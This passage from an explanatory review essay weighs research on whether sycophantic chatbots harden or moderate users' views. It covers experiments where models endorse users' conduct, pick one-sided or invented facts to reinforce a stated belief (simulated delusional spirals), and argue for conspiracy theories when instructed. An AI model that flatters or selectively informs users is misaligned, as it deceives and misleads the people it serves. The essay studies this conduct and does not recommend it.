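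The paper's 2025 preprint suggests that the models' lead is measured in percentage points. It gives the lead on the advice requests as 47% and describes this as the difference from the human baseline of 39%, which makes the models' rate about 86%. It reports the Reddit disputes in the same way, and the lead there can't be a relative increase because the human baseline is 0%. The published 49% appears to be a revised figure, also in percentage points.

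These percentages leave out replies that took no explicit position. For a typical model, only 885 of the replies to the 3,027 advice requests counted, so the 86% figure does not mean that models endorsed the user in 86% of all conversations. Cheng and colleagues also tried definitions that included the other replies, and still found that models affirmed users much more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues first had 804 participants read one of four Reddit disputes and imagine that they had written the post. Some then read GPT-4o's actual verdict that they had done nothing wrong. The others read a reply in the same style that matched the Reddit community's verdict that they were in the wrong. On a seven-point scale, people who read the flattering reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than the others did. They were also 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship,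 for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to do the reverse. The flattered group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects changed little when the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes towards AI. The published version adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

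The flattering chatbot may have influenced people partly by rarely encouraging them to consider the other person's perspective. Fewer than 10% of its messages did so, a far smaller share than the critical chatbot's. In the real conflicts, however, no outside judge decided who was at fault, so some of the people who became more convinced they were in the right may have been correct.

The effects may build up over time. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five further studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships.

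### From quarrels to politics

Flattery could be more powerful in a personal conflict than in a political one. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister is usually the chatbot's only source of information about it, and may not have decided who was to blame. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous situations so that people's views could change. On abortion or immigration, most people have already heard many arguments from both sides, and their friends, party and news sources will keep influencing them after the conversation.

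The outcomes differ too. Cheng and colleagues measured how participants judged their own conduct, which doesn't fall on a left-right scale, and surveyed only one person in each conflict. If both sisters consulted flattering chatbots, each might become more certain that the other was at fault. That would resemble polarisation on a very small scale, but it would not show that Democrats and Republicans were moving apart.

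The closest political parallel is affective polarisation, or dislike of the other side. A chatbot that doesn't ask how a user's sister sees a quarrel might also not ask why someone votes for the other party. Researchers could test this by having people discuss a political opponent instead of a relative, then measuring how warmly they feel towards the opponent's party.

### Users' preference for flattery

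People liked the chatbots that made them more certain. In both experiments in Cheng's preprint, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also had more trust in the flattering model's ability and morality. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose flattering chatbots over disagreeing ones. These preferences give companies a commercial reason to keep chatbots flattering, and training on users' ratings also encourages flattery.

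Users may also fail to recognise flattery as bias. Participants in Rathje's experiments considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. In a 2024 study by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, people noticed that the opposing chatbot was slanted but did not rate the agreeing one as significantly more biased than the neutral one. In Cheng's experiments, people called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

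Someone who prefers a flattering chatbot to one that calls their behaviour morally unacceptable may dislike being scolded, and might be just as happy with a polite, balanced one. These results therefore do not show that people want as much flattery as possible. A later experiment, described in the next section, found lower demand for extra flattery.

### How selected evidence misleads a careful reasoner

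Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that a chatbot's flattery could mislead even a perfectly logical person. They set out to explain "delusional spiralling", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe.

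In their mathematical model, a user starts out thinking vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In each round, she says they are dangerous with a probability equal to her current belief that they are, and otherwise says they are safe. The chatbot then looks at two facts and mentions one. Vaccines are in reality safe, and each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. An impartial chatbot picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the fact.

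The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each message in favour of "dangerous" multiplies the odds of that belief by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5. One such message takes her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Once messages for the belief outnumber those against it by 12, she is over 99% confident.

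The chatbot's replies depend on her own opinions, so the process can feed itself. Suppose she is already 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous:

- An impartial chatbot supports this belief 40% of the time, and her confidence falls on average to 57.7%.
- A fully sycophantic chatbot supports it whenever she voices it, which is 60% of the time, and her confidence rises on average to 61.5%.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flattered to one that always did. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false belief. This almost never happened when the chatbot never flattered, but happened in half of the conversations when it always did. Even a chatbot that flattered in 10% of its replies raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented facts at random, without regard to the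 user's opinion, also misled simulated users, but less often.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two facts supports her, and the chatbot can mention that one. With these numbers, once she is more than about 71% confident in the false belief, a chatbot that always flatters will give her more true facts for it than against it. This is one possible explanation for Rathje's finding that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes.

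The user in these simulations reasons correctly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimates how sycophantic this one is. She was misled much less often. When the chatbot flattered her in most of its replies, she tended to notice and discount them, so moderate flattery was more dangerous to her than constant flattery. A chatbot that selected true facts misled her more often than one that invented facts, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

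If the informed user's assumptions about the chatbot are right, she should wrongly reach 99% confidence no more than about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible. Real people reason less consistently. According to Chandra and colleagues, Torres eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral.

The model also shows how flattery could divide people who began with the same view. In a sample of ten conversations with a chatbot that flattered 80% of the time, all the users started undecided, but some became almost certain of the truth and others of the falsehood. A user's early remarks, which depended partly on chance, determined which view the chatbot reinforced.

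But the simulated user has no other source of information and discusses one question for 100 rounds. A newspaper or a sceptical friend would act like extra impartial messages. The realistic level of flattery is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues take an estimate of 50 to 70% from work by Fanous and colleagues, who found that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The simulations show how a spiral could happen, but not how common spirals are.

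### The 2-4-6 task

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) make a related argument and test it on people. In their model, the chatbot draws examples as if the user's hypothesis were true, and the user mistakes them for examples from the real world. They prove that individual users become more confident, but the average belief across many such users does not change.

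The vaccine example shows why. A user who is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous voices that belief 60% of the time, and when she does, the chatbot has a 60% chance of giving evidence for it. When she voices the opposite belief, the chance of evidence that vaccines are dangerous is 40%. She therefore hears evidence of danger 52% of the time. Her confidence rises to 69% in those cases and falls to 50% in the others, so the average remains 60%. Over many rounds, some users would become sure of one answer and some of the other, but their average belief would be no closer to the truth.

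Batista and Griffiths adapted their experiment from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule. Many guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers increasing by two", and test it with sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. The rule in Wason's version was any increasing sequence, so these tests seemed to confirm the wrong guess. This habit is a form of confirmation bias, and although it can be a sensible way to search, it fails when the guess is a special case of the real rule.

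In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers were even, and a GPT-5.1 chatbot supplied the sequences. The 557 participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 in each of three rounds. The share who found the rule depended on how the chatbot chose its examples:

- 29.5% when it gave random sequences of even numbers, whatever the guess
- 14.1% when it gave sequences that contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14
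- 11.8% when it had instructions to praise the participant, with no instructions about sequences
- 8.4% when it gave sequences that fitted the guess
- 5.9% when it was standard GPT-5.1

Confidence rose by 9.5 points when the sequences fitted people's guesses and by 5.4 points with the standard chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points when the sequences contradicted the guesses and by 56.8 points when the sequences were random. The people who learned most therefore tended to become less confident, which was reasonable because most had begun with a wrong guess.

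The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between sequences that fitted people's guesses and those that contradicted them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The gap between the standard chatbot and random sequences was much larger and clearly significant. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), but this is unlikely to explain such a large fall in confidence.

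As in Rathje's third experiment, the choice of evidence appears to have mattered more than praise or a friendly tone, since people with the enthusiastic chatbot found the rule at least as often as people with the standard one. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the standard chatbot may have treated a guess as a request for supporting examples, or simply continued the pattern in the conversation, so its answers may not have reflected a tendency to please users.

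Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that strong political beliefs might be harder to shift than a guess about three numbers, which people lose nothing by abandoning. But they also suggest that chatbots might be even more agreeable about politics, because developers train them to avoid giving offence.

### Flattery compared with criticism

Many of these designs can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In Cheng's live conversations, the flattered group rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7, and the criticised group at about 4.2. The experiment had no control group without AI, and participants rated themselves only after the conversation, so either chatbot could account for the difference.

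The comparison is still useful to a company deciding how its chatbot should behave. Cheng and colleagues checked that their flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so it is a reasonable stand-in for current products. The critical model is less realistic, because the researchers told it to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable. A company that made its chatbot balanced instead of harsh might see a smaller change in its users.

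Batista and Griffiths included a standard chatbot, and their random sequences show what people could have learned from unbiased evidence. But they had no group without a chatbot, and their task was not political. Sharma, Liao and Xiao compared a neutral chatbot with ordinary web search on political topics and found no difference in how far people's stated attitudes moved.

Rathje's control group provides the best evidence that flattery itself can harden political views, because its members talked with the chatbot about pets and heard no political argument from it. Even this comparison doesn't account for what people would otherwise have read or heard about gun control.

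## Tests of AI advice against no AI advice

A chatbot can change people's minds by disagreeing with them as well as by flattering them, and even a flattering chatbot usually gives users some new information. Its effect on polarisation depends on whether flattery influences users more than disagreement and new information do. Researchers can test this by comparing people who consult a chatbot with similar people who don't.

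### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the specific evidence they had given. Others talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

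The dialogues reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect remained two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper because Costello and colleagues had reported problems with their data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, they had applied the rules for screening participants inconsistently, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 they released corrected data with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and the reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had also reproduced the result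 in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main finding therefore seems sound, although some of the published figures were wrong.

The method also seems to work in other circumstances. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* covers tests with 1,514 Americans after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The researchers concluded that a chatbot could counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging, when there is much less debunking material.

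In these studies the researchers told the chatbot to argue against the theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and those arguing against the theory were not consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the models that argued for the theory as more informative than those that argued against it.

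A simple instruction to give only accurate information made the models much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A conversation with AI can therefore move people towards or away from the evidence, depending on the model and its instructions.

### Shared and rival models

Persuasive chatbots seem to persuade people largely by giving them information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the instructions they gave to models, then compared the number of claims the models made with participants' attitudes afterwards. They measured the accuracy of those claims separately. According to Costello and colleagues, research so far suggests that models persuade because they can present large amounts of relevant evidence clearly.

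A model with a political bias can present evidence that favours one side. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had people talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which it was. In the first of two experiments, participants formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics. Fisher and colleagues concluded that biased AI can influence political decisions, but a model probably has more influence on unfamiliar topics than on those where people already have their own arguments.

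A biased model that everyone shares can still bring the two sides closer together, like the common pull in the earlier toy model. Rival models could divide them, and a small change to the toy model shows when. Leave out flattery, and suppose that every user moves a fraction b of the way towards the chatbot they use. If the two groups start a distance d apart and their chatbots' positions are a distance D apart, the groups end up

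(1 − b) × d + b × D

apart. This is larger than d only when D is larger than d, so rival chatbots divide their users only if they disagree more than the users already did. Take two groups at −0.4 and +0.4, a distance of 0.80, and let b = 0.25:

- With one shared chatbot, the distance falls to 0.60.
- With rival chatbots at −0.3 and +0.3, it falls to 0.75.
- With rival chatbots at −0.8 and +0.8, it grows to 1.00.

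People also have to choose the chatbot that matches their politics. In the last example, the distance would stay at 0.80 if a quarter of each group used the other side's chatbot.

Rival chatbots with fairly moderate positions could still move the views of people in the middle apart. If two people both started at zero, and one used a chatbot at −0.3 while the other used one at +0.3, their views would diverge, even as both chatbots moved users with more extreme views towards the centre.

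### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied ordinary chatbot advice with 1,510 American adults and included a no-AI control. Experiments with persuasive or partisan models can't show the effects of ordinary advice, because the researchers decide which way the model will try to sway people.

They used 30 decision problems from earlier research, which kept them from choosing tasks that would favour a particular result. Participants might divide $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, estimate someone's tax bill, or decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In most tasks, the decision affected their pay.

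Each participant completed ten tasks. After reading about a task, they stated their initial leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions for that task:

- In the control condition, they made the decision without a chatbot.
- In the standard condition, they first talked to a chatbot that had instructions to be friendly and brief.
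- In the more flattering condition, the chatbot also had instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

Every participant went through all three conditions, in different tasks. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the conversation began with a pre-written message that described the decision and stated which way the participant was leaning.

To measure flattery, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that bear on the decisions and had another model record which ones the chatbot raised. They checked a sample of the model's ratings against those of human assistants. On average, 62% of the standard chatbot's arguments supported the user's side, compared with 77% for the more flattering chatbot.

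Conlon and Schwardmann then compared the average decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions. They expressed the difference in standard deviations of the control group's decisions, so that they could combine dollars, percentages and other units:

| Measure | No chatbot | Standard chatbot | More flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments for the user's side | – | 62% | 77% |
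| Shift among people leaning towards a higher answer | – | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Shift among people leaning towards a lower answer | – | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Distance between the two groups | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

With the standard chatbot, people on both sides moved towards each other, and the distance between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more flattering chatbot cancelled most of this effect, so flattery did push people towards polarisation. But the distance was still 0.03 standard deviations smaller than among people who had no chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The estimate is precise enough to make it unlikely that the flattering chatbot increased the distance by more than about 0.04 standard deviations on average, compared with no chatbot.

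The standard chatbot drew people together in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of these effects were at least marginally significant (p < 0.10). The only polarising effect at that level was on how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Chance alone would produce about three results at that level in 30 tasks, so this one is weak evidence of polarisation. The chatbot's tendency to draw people together did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

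The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because three of the tasks offered only two options. Suppose 90% of people who lean towards "yes" and 10% of people who lean towards "no" choose "yes", a gap of 80 points. If a conversation only made a random tenth of each group switch answers, the figures would become 82% and 18%, narrowing the gap to 64 points. The groups would seem to have moved closer together, although the conversation had only confused some people. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with people's certainty about which option was right, the overall narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

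### What researchers had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment and its tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted the opposite result, that a sycophantic chatbot would polarise decisions. Only 10% expected it to draw decisions together at least as much as it did. Senior and junior researchers gave similar answers, as did economists and computer scientists.

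Of the 249 researchers, 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to favour the user's side, but most wrongly predicted how people would respond. Among those who expected people to move closer together, nearly three-quarters thought flattery would backfire, so that more of it would bring people closer. Only six researchers predicted both that the standard chatbot would draw people together and that flattery would push them apart.

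The respondents came from the mailing lists of three research organisations and chose whether to take part, so they may not represent their fields. The survey is still useful evidence against the suspicion that Conlon and Schwardmann found no polarisation because they picked tasks where nobody would expect it.

### Why information might outweigh flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think the standard chatbot brought people's views closer together because its information had more effect than its flattery. Someone who leans towards a decision has probably already thought of the main reasons for it, so if a chatbot gives three reasons in favour and two against, only the two against may be new to them. In one conversation, the chatbot told a participant who leaned towards taking on many paid counting jobs that more jobs would earn more money, but also that repetitive work can feel longer than people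 expect.

This may be why the result differs from the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated. Their simulated user treats every supporting message as new evidence, but a real person may have already taken the same argument into account.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest two other reasons why a moderately flattering chatbot might inform people. A little validation may make them more willing to listen to the other side. People may also discount a chatbot's encouragement, as an employer might discount high marks from a school that gives them to everyone. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

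In tasks with correct answers, people who used the standard chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than the control group's. This is the best evidence that they learned something, because random confusion would not have made them more accurate. The chatbot also seemed to have a larger effect on people who had misunderstood a task at first, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Extra time to think does not seem to explain the result, because people's answers did not converge more in tasks where they took longer.

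The content of the conversation mattered more than its tone. The share of arguments that supported the user's side predicted the effect on decisions better than how much the chatbot agreed with the user, and flattering language was the weakest predictor. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts changed political attitudes more than validation did.

The standard chatbot also made people more certain that they had chosen well, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign that people found it informative. But the more flattering chatbot made people even more certain while reducing their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. People's confidence in a decision is therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot has taught them.

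When a decision has no correct answer, making people's choices more alike does not necessarily improve them. Two people may send different amounts to a stranger because they hold different values. If a chatbot leads them to send the same amount, it has reduced polarisation, but one or both may now be choosing an amount that fits their values less well.

### Whether chatbots will become more flattering

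The standard chatbot's result would be less reassuring if commercial chatbots were more flattering than that chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 54 other models from eight companies the same instructions and the experiment's opening messages. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. About 65% were less one-sided than the standard chatbot, and all were less one-sided than the more flattering chatbot.

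Since 2024 the models have become only slightly more one-sided, and the trend could be due to chance. If it continued, the average model would take about ten years to match the more flattering chatbot. But a company can change a model much faster, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

A rough calculation suggests that a chatbot slightly more one-sided than the flattering version would begin to polarise people. Between the two versions, each additional percentage point of arguments supporting the user reduced the narrowing by about 0.012 standard deviations. At that rate, the narrowing would disappear when about 80% of the arguments favoured the user, and people would move apart above that level. The estimate extends a straight line through two averages, and nobody tested a chatbot with more than 77% of its arguments in the user's favour.

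The comparison of models also used only first replies, from models that had no memory of the user. The profile experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that some models would agree more readily with a user they had information about.

On five-point scales, users in this experiment rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the standard one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. The differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that companies can always please people by flattering them more.

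Cheng, Rathje and their colleagues found that people preferred flattering chatbots, but their studies compared these with chatbots that criticised or disagreed with users. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of flattery users like best.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people seek AI advice where it is most likely to polarise them, which could make the effects of flattery worse. Participants most wanted a chatbot's help with complex tasks and tasks with correct answers, and were less interested in using one for moral decisions.

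Frequent AI users were no more vulnerable than the others. The 68% of participants who used AI at least weekly moved together more than the rest did (p = 0.02). This was one of several comparisons between groups of users, which makes a chance result more likely. The comparison also doesn't show the effect of months of use, because frequent users may have differed from the others before they started using AI.

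### Short conversations about impersonal decisions

The conversations in the experiment lasted at most four minutes, and people and chatbots exchanged about nine messages in total. About 86% of participants sent the ready-made opening message without editing it. Participants could also earn a bonus for staying engaged and on topic, so they may have attended more closely to the chatbot's arguments than they would at home. Someone who returns to the same chatbot every evening gives it many more chances to reinforce a belief, especially if it can draw on their earlier conversations.

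The decisions also gave people few reasons to defend a political identity. One task was about a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation, and others were about redistribution and carbon emissions. None was about abortion, immigration or which party to support. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery could have stronger effects where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

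According to their summary of the work by Rathje and colleagues, standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised issues, whereas models instructed to flatter or disagree sometimes did. If so, ordinary chatbots neither hardened nor moderated people's political views in those experiments. The narrowing that Conlon and Schwardmann found may not extend to issues on which people have already heard most of the arguments.

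Of the participants, 58.7% had at least a four-year degree, compared with 33.6% of American adults. The main comparisons between participants are based on their use of AI and attitudes towards it, rather than their education. Less educated people might benefit more from a chatbot's information if more of it is new to them, but they might also be less likely to notice which arguments it has left out.

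An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that 98% of users on each side moved inwards by 0.15 standard deviations and the other 2% moved outwards by 2. The average would still be an inward shift of about 0.11, close to what Conlon and Schwardmann found. Their result is therefore evidence against polarisation among typical users, but not against the rare spirals that Chandra and colleagues tried to explain.

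To measure lasting effects, researchers would need to randomly assign people either to use a chatbot with memory for several months or not to use one, then track both groups' opinions after the experiment ended.

### The case that chatbots moderate public opinion

Some commentators have made a broader claim than Conlon and Schwardmann, that chatbots could reverse the polarising effects of social media. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes with approval an essay by the writer Dan Williams, who describes language models as "a technocratising force". Social media gave a large audience to people outside established institutions. In Williams's view, chatbots shift influence back towards experts because they favour expert opinion.

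Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, gives a commercial reason to expect this. Social media companies profit from engagement, he argues, while AI companies build their models mainly for businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers. People who consult a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed would therefore get better information. His argument depends on companies giving the public the same accurate models, without adjusting them to prolong conversations.

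The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure chatbots' effect on people's political views in his March 2026 column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He concluded that every major chatbot nudges people towards more moderate views. He also found that chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are overrepresented among people who post on social media. Hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre on average when the chatbot knew their politics.

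James Rosen-Birch criticised Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, the users were language models, half of which were instructed to hold beliefs based on survey data. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the original opinion (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%). Rosen-Birch objects that the experiment cited for this weighting tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, so it can't show how much an ordinary conversation changes people's opinions.

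If Rosen-Birch describes the calculation correctly, it makes moderation very likely from the start. Suppose two users hold opinions of 10 and 90 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the chatbot flatters them somewhat by replying at 40 and 60. Their new opinions are 16 and 84, so the gap shrinks from 80 points to 68. If the chatbot repeated each user's opinion exactly, the gap would stay the same, and it could grow only if the chatbot took more extreme positions than its users. Yet a real person might become more extreme after hearing a moderate chatbot praise their reasoning, and an average of the two positions can't represent that.

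Rosen-Birch goes too far when he says that the column ignores sycophancy, since Burn-Murdoch did test chatbots that knew the user's politics. But those tests measured only how chatbots answer, and he still used a formula for how people respond. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment offers a partial check with real people, whose decisions converged by about a fifth. That is close to what a 20% weight on a shared position would produce, but most of the decisions were non-political. They report that standard chatbots had no effect on polarised issues, which suggests that 20% is too high for politics.

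Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasts the column with a report on "AI psychosis", a term for delusions that chatbots may reinforce. The column reports averages, which can't rule out such cases.

Mihm (2026) warns in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* that if chatbots succeed in bringing people together, the resulting consensus could become a new kind of groupthink. Drawing both sides towards expert opinion improves their beliefs when the experts are right, but it can also spread the experts' errors to both sides. Fewer people would then hold a competing view that might lead them to question those errors.
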